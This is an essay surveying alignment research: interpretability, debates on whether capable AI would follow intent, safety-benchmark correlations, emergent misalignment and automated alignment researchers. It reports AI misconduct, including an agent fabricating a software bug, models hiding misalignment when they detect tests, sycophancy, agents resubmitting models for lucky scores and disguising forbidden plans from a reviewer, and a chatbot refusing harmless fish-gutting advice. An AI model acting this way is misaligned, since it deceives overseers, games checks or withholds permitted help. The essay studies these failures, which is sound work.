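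Gurnee and colleagues used a more indirect method. They interrupted a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, partway through each of ten thousand tasks, asked it to reflect on what it was doing, and trained it to reply with two to four paragraphs about the relevant principles. They never trained it on how to continue the tasks. They then tested it, without asking for any reflection, by having it write progress reports in cases where an AI agent had failed to find a software bug and made one up. On a scale where 0 is a full admission and 1 is presenting the fake bug as real, its average score fell from 0.25 before the training to 0.07 after.

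They could also check why the score had fallen. After training, words such as "ethical" and "honestly" appeared in the lens more often. Removing the directions for 176 such words raised the trained model's score back up to 0.22 but did not affect the original model. In a second test, which used deceptive role-play, removing them undid only part of the improvement. This is fairly good evidence that knowledge of a network's internals can help people change its behaviour. It is harder to tell whether the training changed the model's goals, because a reminder to be honest can improve someone's behaviour without changing what they want.

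A forum comment, *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?*, mentions a more ambitious possibility called "retargeting the search". If researchers could find the part of a network that plans and the place where it represents its goal, they could replace the goal without changing the planning. Reversing the sign of a chess program's scoring rule similarly changes what the program aims for while leaving its search intact. Nobody has shown that large networks are organized in a way that would allow this.

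Somebody still has to decide which principles to train into a model. The researchers in the reflection experiment took theirs from Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave. They didn't find them by examining Haiku. The same procedure could presumably train a model to reflect on loyalty to its owner or on the importance of never admitting mistakes. A network trained on human writing may well contain a good description of what people value, and interpretability might help someone find it. But it will also contain a good description of what flatters people, and anyone choosing between the two needs a reason beyond their presence in the network.

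This evidence suggests that researchers can detect some bad goals in a network, at least planted ones, and change some of its behavior. I can't find any case in which researchers learned which goal a network ought to have by examining it.

### The dispute over complete reverse engineering

Neel Nanda, who led the work on the addition network, now leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In late 2025 the team announced that it was no longer trying to reverse-engineer whole networks, a change he explained in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025). Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for a podcast, reports that Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead".

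The team gives its reasons in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Large networks pack many concepts into the same numbers, and when researchers remove one part to see what it does, other parts may compensate. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, hoping they would turn any activity in a network into something readable. The autoencoders' reconstructions kept leaving out part of the original activity, and nobody knew how much error was acceptable. The team also predicted that detectors built from the readable features would cope better with unfamiliar inputs, but they mostly didn't. The team still thinks the method is good for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

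The team now wants researchers to start with simple methods and measure whether they solve a specific problem. Its favourite example is an earlier experiment with Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's tests had found a misalignment rate of 0% because the model recognized that it was being tested. Researchers compared the model's internal activity on a single pair of contrasting prompts, subtracted the difference while the model ran, and found a rate of about 8%. They got this result while understanding very little of what was going on inside the model.

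Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI but is writing for himself, disagrees in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares pragmatic methods to finding a software bug by printing a few values at a time. Each value gives a small and possibly misleading clue, whereas a debugger shows what the program is doing at every step and can reveal at once that half of the programmer's assumptions were wrong. He also expects future AI to differ a lot from today's, and people who know why a method works have some chance of noticing when it is about to stop working.

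Gao thinks the field is making progress. In 2022, researchers explained one simple language-model behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between words, each with 64 channels. His team has since explained similarly complex behaviour with about half a dozen channels and neurons. This required training new models with far fewer connections, so the method doesn't yet work on existing models. He hopes the work will lead to a fully understood equivalent of GPT-1, the first model in OpenAI's GPT series, but he admits that every current method scores zero on the strictest proposed measures of understanding.

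A commenter on his post doubts that full understanding is possible even in principle. A person can't hold all the detail of a large network in their head. If they looked up only the part relevant to a question, they couldn't be certain of the answer without ruling out hidden structure everywhere else. Nanda and colleagues did something close to this for the addition network by deleting everything outside the five frequencies and checking that the network still worked.

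The pragmatic approach also has a drawback. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that if interpretability has to beat simpler methods on every task, researchers will drop work that produces understanding in favor of whatever performs best. By that standard, AuditBench would be a reason to give up most work on internals, but that work may matter most for future models that conceal their goals much better. It seems sensible for some researchers to keep trying for full understanding, if only because the simpler methods might fail without warning.

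Who is right hardly matters for choosing which goal to give an AI. Even a perfect debugger only shows what a program does, so a programmer has to know its purpose already to judge whether it is working correctly.

### Whether the same knowledge speeds up AI

Understanding how a network works can also help people build a better one. A Stanford essay, *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, gives several examples. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a method for examining image networks to find a network that set a new record. A later example is the discovery of induction heads, the parts of a language model that continue repeated patterns. If "Harry Potter" appears early in a text, they help the model predict "Potter" when "Harry" appears again. According to the essay, this discovery helped improve the state space model, which keeps a running summary of what it has read and is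 a rival to the transformer.

The essay lists these as achievements in reply to sceptics who say that interpretability has contributed little to the progress of AI. Those sceptics have unintentionally given the best reply to the safety objection. If the large advances came from elsewhere, stopping interpretability research would slow AI down very little and would deprive people of a way to check it.

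That reply works better for some results than for others. A list of words that reveals a faked bug isn't much use to someone trying to build a more powerful model. Reflection training might be, since the method isn't restricted to ethics, and developers could try training a model to reflect on good mathematical habits instead. The reply is weakest for Gao's goal, a complete account of how a frontier model reasons. Such an account would be much closer to Soares's example of probability theory than to interval arithmetic, because anyone who had it could start removing the wasteful parts of the model's reasoning and improving the rest.

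## Language models: knowing what people want and acting on it

Companies that build language models know how to train them but understand little about how the trained models work. A model learns what a promise is, or that people don't want cats put in ovens, because people write about such things, not because anyone programs in a definition or a rule. It can't predict what people write well without learning a lot about what they want.

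So this method of making models capable also provides some of the knowledge that alignment needs. In Russell's example, a household robot cooks the cat because its objective doesn't account for the cat. Any recent chatbot could identify that as a mistake. The debate over whether such understanding would be enough for alignment began before these models existed.

### Whether a clever machine would correct itself

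People often argue that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would also be clever enough to understand its instructions, and so would follow them. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, gives a more careful version. The nanny is a superintelligent machine that is told to make people happy and puts everyone on a dopamine drip, whether they like it or not. Loosemore thinks this story contradicts itself, because the machine is so intelligent that nobody can stop it, yet it believes that benevolence could mean doing something violent to people against their will. He writes that most of us would question the sanity of a person who suggested this.

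His argument doesn't assume that the machine shares human values. It goes roughly like this:

1. The machine knows that its reasoning can go wrong, since its concepts are vague, its information goes out of date and it has to cut its calculations short.
2. Its programmers tell it that the drip is not what they meant, which is a sign that its reasoning has gone wrong.
3. It will carry on regardless only if it treats its own conclusions as beyond question. Loosemore calls this the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility".
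4. No coherent machine could accept that doctrine while knowing that it makes mistakes.

He predicts that a machine with this flaw would notice it and redesign itself to take more account of context. The paper says the machine would make itself safe, but in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, an essay version of the same argument, he says only that it would become "(probably) safer".

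The problem is in the second step. Suppose the machine's goal is to maximize dopamine in human brains, and its programmers say they wanted people to have happy lives. The machine can believe them and still find no mistake in its conclusion that drips produce the most dopamine. Likewise, someone who becomes a chess champion when their parents wanted a pianist hasn't made an error of logic. The programmers' complaint shows that something has gone wrong only if the machine is trying to do what they meant, which is the point that had to be established.

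Loosemore's partial answer is to add code that checks each plan with the programmers before the machine acts. Yudkowsky had objected that a machine might rewire the programmers' brains to make them approve. Loosemore asks why it would do that before checking, if its instructions are to check first. That's a fair point, because a rule about what to do first isn't the same as a goal of maximizing approval. But then the safety comes from the checking code, and somebody has to write that code and make sure it keeps controlling what the machine does.

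He was more right about what people would build. He complained that the disaster stories all assume a machine with explicit goal statements and a planner that works through them, and said that nobody had ever built such a machine with anything like human abilities. He proposed instead a system that settles its behaviour by satisfying many weak constraints at once, with no single statement of its goal, and cited the world's roughly seven billion people as working examples. Language models are much closer to this design than to the machine in the disaster stories. But some people are sociopaths, like those in Byrnes's examples, who understand perfectly well what others want and don't necessarily act on it.

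Rob Bensinger of MIRI had replied to an earlier version of Loosemore's argument in 2013. He agreed that a superintelligence would understand the instruction "be friendly", probably better than the person who gave it. But he objected that programmers have to write the first version of the machine without the finished superintelligence's help. That first version is too simple to understand what friendliness is, and the goals they give it determine what it later turns itself into.

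A machine's makers also can't just tell its first version to adopt better goals once it is clever enough to understand them. They would have to describe "better" in terms it can already use, and a mistake in the description would last. The finished machine might know exactly what its makers had meant and have no reason to act on it. Soares and Fallenstein make the same point by noting that people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction don't then start to disapprove of contraception.

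Bensinger's argument is a good reply to the idea that understanding automatically produces obedience. But he pictured programmers who have to write down a goal before the machine understands any language, whereas language models understand a good deal about friendliness before developers start training them to be friendly.

### GPT-4 and the older warnings

Barnett (2023) bases an argument on that reversal in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. He argues that OpenAI's GPT-4 is evidence that part of the alignment problem is easier than MIRI's researchers had said.

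Yudkowsky illustrated the difficulty with a wish. You wish for your mother to be further from the middle of a burning building, and the machine throws her out of it. Soares used the enchanted broom from *Fantasia*, which floods the room when Mickey Mouse orders it to fill a cauldron. Barnett points out that GPT-4, unlike the broom, generally does what people mean and gives reasonable answers to most ethical questions.

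Barnett distinguishes three things an AI might do. It might understand human values without telling anyone what it knows. It might provide a usable function, so that people can describe any outcome to it and find out how good that outcome is. Or it might care about those values and act on them. Barnett says that MIRI never doubted that a superintelligence would understand human values, and he doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about them. He claims that GPT-4 was close to providing the usable function about as well as an average person could, and he thinks MIRI expected that function to be hard to get. In terms of the reinforcement learning formula, developers would have an r that nobody had to write out by hand.

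Yudkowsky replied that since 1996 he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people will approve of. He had always thought the hard part was shaping what it prefers. He thinks the complexity of human values matters because a complicated target is harder to get into a machine's preferences than a simple one, even when the machine already has a perfect description of it. Barnett answered that he had never accused Yudkowsky of thinking the prediction would be hard.

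One reader tried to restate the dispute as a question of how long a message the programmers must send. If values are complicated, the message has to be long and exactly right. Barnett's side can say that it is now very short: call GPT and ask it what's good. A sceptic replied that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" is just as short, and nobody thinks this solves alignment. Somebody else thought the comparison was unfair to language models, because a person on the phone is slow and knows nothing about the situation, while a language model could be part of the AI and use everything the AI knows.

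The phone objection is right that access to good judgement doesn't make a machine act on it. But developers can ask a model about each of a million training examples, which they couldn't do by phoning a person. That makes the specification problem much easier to work on. It doesn't solve the problem, because a powerful planner could still find strange outcomes that the model misjudges, as in Byrnes's critique of LeCun.

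The two sides also had different standards in mind. Barnett meant the judgements ordinary people would make. Yudkowsky has also written about what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought for longer, which Barnett treats as an ideal and not as the minimum for survival. Another reply to Barnett was that nobody should make a superintelligence act on everyday morality. On this view, goals such as having little impact and accepting correction would be safer, but people don't live by them, so the training text wouldn't contain them. A commenter objected that people do write about these goals, so a model can learn what they are.

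Some of these predictions can be checked. Barnett quotes one of Yudkowsky's colleagues admitting that they hadn't expected AI to handle language so well before it could match people at science. The timing matters because developers can use a model's grasp of what they want while the model is still weak enough to correct. Nobody can yet check MIRI's main prediction, that a superintelligence would understand human values and pursue something else.

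One commenter asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicts what people prefer and doesn't also prefer it, and what they would expect to see if it did prefer it. Another, Vojta Kovarik, was willing to say that current models do care about people's preferences. He thinks the real issue is whether a much more capable system would still care while pursuing a goal hard and for a long time. He would be more hopeful if developers could make models that nobody can trick into breaking their rules, without relying on extra filters.

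Barnett has since gone further in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*. He grants that GPT-4's ethical behaviour might be fake, but finds it more plausible that alignment generalizes well, as it does in people. He adds that this doesn't immediately show that an AI smarter than people would be easy to align. His claim is also about plausibility, and in a chat an aligned model would give much the same answers as one that is good at pretending to be aligned.

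### Training for what people prefer

The usual way to turn a text predictor into an assistant is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which OpenAI used in 2022 for InstructGPT. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to give each answer a score r that predicts their choices. A common formula for the chance that someone prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

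If the two scores are equal, the chance is 50%, and if A's score is 2 higher, it is about 88%. Developers then train the language model to write answers that score well.

Training a language model on people's choices between answers improves capability and alignment at the same time, because people like answers that are correct and that address the question they asked. The training formula is based only on which answer someone chose, not why, so it can't separate capability from alignment, or either of them from flattery.

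So it is hard to say what a high score for "alignment" means. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, describe the argument that training a model on human preferences amounts to making it smarter, because people prefer smarter models. They then measured how far various safety tests simply track capability. They took 26 chat models and combined their results on 12 capability tests into one score for each model, which captured about 71% of the variation. Then they compared the models' order on that score with their order on each safety test, using Spearman's rank correlation:

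ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two positions. If the orders match exactly, ρ is 100%, and if one is the reverse of the other it is −100%. With five models, swapping the top two brings it down to 90%. Ren and colleagues arranged every test so that a higher score means a safer model:

| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
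|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats different groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the answer the user wants | −66.8% |

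For comparison, the correlation between the maths sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, is 81.5%. By that standard, ETHICS is practically another capability test. A company could train a bigger model, see its ETHICS score rise and announce progress on safety. The paper's title refers to this practice.

The tests at the top of the table mostly measure what a model knows, while the bottom two measure what it does. More capable models were better at recognizing what is right, but they were also more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. Someone on Bensinger's side of the argument would expect something like this. Preference training can't fully explain the flattery, because models without any chat training showed nearly the same correlation (−65.6%).

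This evidence is limited. Only two of the tests measure moral behaviour, and scores on one of them, MACHIAVELLI, hardly varied between models. Ren and colleagues warn against trusting the distinction between knowledge and behaviour without measuring each new test. The models are also very old. However, Chang (2026) notes in *Architectural Wisdom* that sycophancy has persisted while models have become much more capable.

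### Why the two might rise together

Companies' more capable models tend to agree better with people's moral intuitions. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, attribute this largely to deliberate and expensive safety training. They say capable models that never had such training, or had it removed, don't show the same agreement. If the firms that can afford the most computing power also employ the most safety staff, capability and good behaviour will rise together even if neither causes the other. The link would then disappear if competition led those firms to cut their safety budgets.

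*Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) proposes that the relationship between reasoning and truthfulness changes with a model's size. It compares scores on HellaSwag, a reasoning test, with scores on TruthfulQA. Across the eight Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), the correlation is −0.989, a nearly perfect inverse relationship. Among models above 7 billion parameters from several other families, it is above +0.78. The paper interprets this as a transition at some critical size, below which improving a model's reasoning makes it less truthful and above which both improve together.

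That would be good news if it held for honesty in general. But the first figure comes from a single model family, and the second from several families whose makers used different data and methods, so the change may have little to do with size. Also, a model that repeats a common misconception isn't lying, and Ren and colleagues' evidence suggests that TruthfulQA mostly tests knowledge.

### Working out what the user wants

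Most tests of capability state the task exactly, and real users rarely do. Dai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, separated the ability to do a task from the ability to work out which task somebody has in mind. (A POMDP is a standard mathematical description of acting when part of the situation is hidden. Here the hidden part is what the user wants.)

In one of their cases, the user wants a particular toy excavator for children over three. A second AI plays the user and begins with something like "I need something to keep him busy". The model being tested can ask questions for up to 15 turns before it commits itself. After each turn, in a separate conversation that doesn't give anything away, it ranks 15 possible tasks, one of which is the right one. Its score depends on where it has put the right task when it commits:

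score = 1 − (position − 1) / 14

First place scores 1, eighth scores 0.5 and last scores 0.

Dai and colleagues tested 14 models on shopping, professional work and computer tasks, with reasoning switched off or set as low as possible. When the user started out vague, the models ranked the right task first only 22% of the time in shopping, 28% in professional work and 32% in computer tasks. Once they knew what to buy, all 14 could do the shopping, with capability scores between 81% and 88%. But their average scores for finding out what to buy ranged from 0.28, which means ranking the right product about 11th, to 0.81, which means ranking it about 4th.

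On the other two kinds of task, the models differed a lot in capability, so the researchers could measure how much capability mattered. Capability explained 43% of the differences between models in professional work and 50% in computer tasks. A further 39% in each case came from something unrelated to capability, though the evidence for this is weaker in professional work, where it just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Models that were good at finding out what the user wanted in one area also tended to be good at it in the others, even after the researchers allowed for capability.

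The models could draw the right conclusion from good questions but didn't ask good questions themselves. The researchers had 50 people play the assistant, with five products and a less vague user. These people found the right product 48% of the time, compared with about 25% for the median model and 36.9% for the best. When the models guessed from the conversations people had conducted, their median rose to 49.5%. In their own conversations, GPT-5.4, for instance, made its choice after about two turns on average, whatever the subject. With so few products, the human lead over the best model could be luck, but luck is a less likely explanation for the rise from 25% to 49.5%.

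After further training with reinforcement learning, one small model ranked the right product first 23.6% of the time, up from 15.2%. The training rewarded a good final ranking and applied a small penalty for each turn. The share of cases in which the model was confidently wrong fell from 53% to 19%. So developers can train this ability directly, without waiting for it to improve as models become more capable.

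"Task alignment" in this study means working out what somebody wants. A model could be excellent at this and still do something other than what the person wants, or use what it learned to sell them a more expensive toy. But the study shows that even the knowledge half of alignment is partly separate from capability. Loosemore and most of those who replied to Barnett took that knowledge for granted.

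### Whether misbehaviour grows with capability

Other researchers have looked for a direct link between how capable a model is and how often it misbehaves. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) put 12 leading models in charge of simulated vending businesses and examined the emails they sent one another. How much money a model made was almost unrelated to how many misaligned emails it sent (rank correlation −0.07). The stronger models also didn't target the weaker ones.

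With only 12 models, that is weak evidence that no link exists. By the usual rough calculation, a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to +0.5 could easily produce such a result. One company's last few releases would be even weaker evidence, because they differ in training data, safety training and testing as well as in capability.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked a different question. When a capable model fails, does it consistently pursue the wrong thing, or does it just behave erratically? Suppose a bakery wants an AI to order 10 sacks of flour a day. One AI always orders 14. Another orders 6 on half the days and 14 on the rest. The average squared error is 16 for both, but the first AI has a steady bias and the second is right on average. The researchers separate the two kinds of error:

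error = bias² + variance

They call the share that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 for the first AI and 1 for the second.

They applied a version of this, adapted for probabilities, to questions on science, general knowledge, programming and safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more of its error came from variance. This held even when they compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Size had a mixed effect. In the Qwen3 family, larger models were more coherent on easy questions and tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. The researchers also trained networks of different sizes to imitate a simple optimizer, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As the networks got bigger, their bias shrank much faster than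 their variance, which suggests that they learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal. This is some comfort to anyone worried about the dopamine nanny, but less than it seems. A share can rise while the thing itself falls. If bias² drops from 9 to 1 and variance from 3 to 1, incoherence doubles from 25% to 50%, although the model has become better in both respects. Variance is also the easier part to fix. Averaging the answers from several attempts reduces it and leaves the bias alone, so the bakery could average the second AI's orders over enough attempts and get close to 10, but the first would go on ordering 14. (An agent often can't do this in the real world, where it may be impossible to take an action back and try again.)

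Their tasks mostly had clear right answers, and they say that the training objectives were not seriously wrong. They divide bias itself into two parts:

bias = (behaviour − training objective) + (training objective − what people intended)

The first part is the generalization problem and the second is the specification problem. Greater capability may shrink the first part along with the variance, but it does not shrink the second, because a better learner learns the wrong objective more exactly. Hägele and colleagues worry that the second part would dominate where the objective is poor. Their evidence for incoherence therefore comes from cases where someone had already solved most of the specification problem.

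### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models to write code with security flaws. The models then started to behave badly in ways unrelated to programming, and some declared themselves to be Nazis. The training had generalized from one kind of bad behaviour to many others. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

Larger models seem more prone to this kind of misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the insecure-code training on 13 models and found a correlation of 0.67 between a model's size and how much its alignment got worse, which means size accounted for 45% of the variation. The largest model, DeepSeek-V3.1 with 671 billion parameters, changed most, and the smallest hardly changed. The result depends on a few models with more than 200 billion parameters, and one 20-billion-parameter model moved slightly in the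 opposite direction. But the paper also cites an experiment by Chua and colleagues, who trained models from a single family on medical data. The misalignment rate was about 42% for a model with 32 billion parameters and between 0 and 9% for one with 8 billion.

Some of this may not be misalignment. Narrow training can damage a model, and a damaged model may give a false answer because it has forgotten the true one, or agree with a misleading user because it can no longer spot the error. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested this explanation on behaviours scored against a correct answer. Models that lost more capability did tend to look more misaligned, as the explanation predicts. The paper then compared matched pairs of models that had similar training, except that only one model in each pair saw the harmful material. Both lost about the same amount of capability, but on average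 measured misalignment rose by 0.261 in the models that saw the harmful material and fell by 0.023 in the others. Lost capability therefore can't explain most of the effect.

Nobody could have predicted from the training recipe alone that training a model on bad code would affect what it says about Nazis. Researchers found out by trying it. With a better mechanistic understanding, they might have predicted it.

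The same result also has a more hopeful interpretation. If bad traits tend to occur together, perhaps good ones do too, and training a model to be honest and careful in a few areas will also make it behave decently in many others that its developers never thought to cover.

Yudkowsky and Soares respond on their book's website, in *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*. They call the result slightly good news and expect it to make fairly weak AIs more useful than they had thought. They doubt that it helps with superintelligence, because whatever a model has learned to group together as "good" is probably not quite what people value. It might, for instance, give too much weight to what most people approve of and too little to uncomfortable truths. They mention chatbots that refuse harmless requests, such as one that wouldn't explain how to gut a fish on the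 grounds that this was unethical. Such an error is a nuisance in a chatbot, but they think it could be disastrous in a machine powerful enough to remake the world according to its own idea of goodness.

They also argue that a model can have a concept of goodness without being driven by it. ChatGPT would say that nobody should encourage the delusions of a person with psychosis, and then it encouraged them itself. A little training is enough to make a model profess either virtue or vice, so they ask what determines which character it plays. They think nobody knows how to train an AI to robustly pursue one particular concept, let alone that concept and nothing else.

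The second argument is stronger. The first applies mainly to a machine that pushes its idea of goodness to extremes, and Hägele and colleagues give some reason to doubt that language models pursue anything so single-mindedly. The second counts against the hopeful reading whatever a superintelligence would be like, because training on insecure code so easily made these models behave badly. If a small amount of narrow training can change a model's whole character, developers can use it to improve the model, but a careless supplier of training data, or anyone else able to fine-tune the model, can make it worse. The experiment on 13 models measured only the shift towards bad behaviour. It did not test whether narrow training in something good, such as pointing out security flaws to the user, would also improve the largest models the most.

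## AI systems that do AI research

The statistician I. J. Good suggested in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that a clever enough machine might tell people how to control it. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control." As Gizmodo points out, people who quote this sentence usually leave out the condition.

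Relying on a machine to tell us how to control it is circular. A machine that isn't docile might lie, or give advice that works only until it no longer needs anyone's trust. People can rely on its advice only if it is already fairly well aligned, which means they must have solved part of the problem without it.

They could escape the circle if they could check the AI's advice without trusting the AI, as they can with a mathematical proof. They could also start with an AI too weak to do much harm, use it to help align a slightly stronger one, and continue from there. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a leading proposal for aligning superintelligence. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, AI companies have effectively admitted that they will have to hand safety work to AI once it starts improving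 itself. But starting with a weak AI still requires checking, because somebody has to know at each step whether the next system is aligned.

### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

The most detailed test so far is by Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They gave agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the job of fixing ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters:

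| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up the truth to agree with the user |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request because someone disguised it |
| Prompt injection | Obeys an instruction hidden in a document it is reading |
| Power seeking | Acts covertly or harmfully to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | Under pressure, says something it has the information to know is false |
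| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Writes differently about people because of their demographic group |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information when it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

After four agents had surveyed the published research, five others worked on each failure in parallel. Each agent chose a method, wrote a short paper describing it, trained the small model for about half an hour on one GPU, and sent the result to a separate program for scoring. It could read the other agents' results before trying again, and this continued for up to 48 hours. The agents could use almost any training method, but they couldn't copy the behaviour of a stronger model or train on the test questions.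 Another instance of Opus 4.8 read their code before each run to enforce these rules.

Each failure had three to five tests. The score on a test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

If a model was honest in 40% of cases before training and 70% after, the method closed half the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined the tests with a geometric mean, which multiplies n scores together and takes the nth root. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third would have an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero, so the agents had to improve on every test. They also had to avoid a clear drop in the model's general knowledge, maths or ability to follow instructions.

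For all ten failures, the best method also beat the untrained model on a further test the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues chose for wider testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also nearly always reduced the bad behaviour in Petri, an automated audit that tries to provoke it in simulated conversations.

### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues asked 28 people for ideas about seven of the ten failures. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which Chen and colleagues then tested. For every failure, the agents found a method that beat the best human one, after 6.4 hours on average. For deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and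 the people 20%.

Unlike the agents, the people never saw how well their ideas worked, so they couldn't improve them. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, so some of their advantage is luck. If 150 methods were equally good and random error in the scores had a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the luckiest would look about 8 points better than it was. That can't explain a lead of 65 points, but 150 rounds of feedback might explain a lot of it. Chen and colleagues interpret the result as evidence for a division of labour, rather than as a direct comparison, with people choosing the tests, agents finding promising methods, and people refining them.

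The agents mostly used familiar methods. To reduce sycophancy, they trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers in 98% of attempts, building on an approach that human researchers published in 2023. To reduce power seeking, they trained it to prefer some answers over others in 95% of attempts, which is also standard. Giving new runs a human idea to start from did not affect their performance, but the agents in every run had already read the human literature. The experiment shows that an AI can choose, adapt and tune existing alignment methods very efficiently. It provides much less evidence that an AI could invent the methods that a superintelligence might require.

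Chen and colleagues also searched the records of all 1,601 attempts for cheating and found it in 39. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score, which one agent described as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In eight, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the reported methods came from an attempt in which they detected cheating. But Opus 4.8 confirmed the suspected cases, so it was partly checking its own work, and Chen and colleagues say the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

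### A model that trained a slightly stronger one

The main experiment used a strong model to fix much weaker ones, whereas Good's problem is how to align something stronger. Chen and colleagues therefore asked Claude Sonnet 5 to fix all ten failures in an early version of Opus 4.8, which is slightly more capable (158 versus 156 on a general capability index). The agent could only create training data this time, and it tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best solution used around 2,400 examples and brought the early version's alignment score on the Petri audit to 65%. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

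This result is encouraging for the plan of aligning each system with help from the one before. But the early version had already had some training on alignment-related data, and Sonnet 5 picked its best solution using the same audit that produced the 65%, so that figure probably makes the result look slightly better than it is. Nobody knows whether the improvement would last if developers then trained the model heavily on other tasks. The capability difference was also only two points, so the method may not work when the gap is much larger.

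### The same model on open-ended research

AI systems already do a lot of AI research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind the figure. The figure measures who led the research, not its quality.

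In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the quality of research done by AI agents. They took the central questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent built on Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate credits for experiments to answer each question and write a paper. The human researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the agent's papers as they would any conference submission.

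The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents had come up with research directions much like the authors' own but dismissed them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and spent less than half their budget for model use. Automated reviewers pointed out many of the problems the authors later raised, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their findings.

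Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. Two papers are still a very small sample, and the reviewers, who knew that an AI had written them, may have preferred the approach they would have taken themselves. Kirgis and colleagues plan to run more tests with newer models, which may do better.

Opus 4.8 outperformed 28 safety researchers on one set of problems but couldn't write an acceptable paper on another. The most likely reason is that it received a score after every attempt in the small-model experiment, whereas in the other experiment it had to decide for itself what would count as an answer and when to start again. This difficulty isn't specific to alignment, because Kirgis and colleagues were studying AI research in general.

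### Research that nobody can easily check

The usual argument that capability will advance faster than alignment is that capability is easier to check. Developers who want a model to be better at programming can train it, give it programs to write, see how many work, and adjust the training. The equivalent test for the alignment of a very powerful system would be to give it real opportunities to do serious harm and see whether it took them. Nobody can do that safely, so researchers rely on substitutes such as testing honesty, experimenting on weaker models and examining a network's internals. Someone then has to judge how well the results predict what the powerful system would do if it could cause serious harm.

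Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute think this judgement could go badly wrong even if no AI is trying to deceive anyone. They distinguish crisp tasks, where experts can agree on whether an answer is right, from fuzzy ones, where they can't. The worst are fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically mistaken. If people train an agent by rewarding research they approve of, it will learn to avoid the mistakes they notice, and the remaining mistakes will be ones people tend to miss.

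Some of these mistakes may be ones no person would make. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test to the model being tested.

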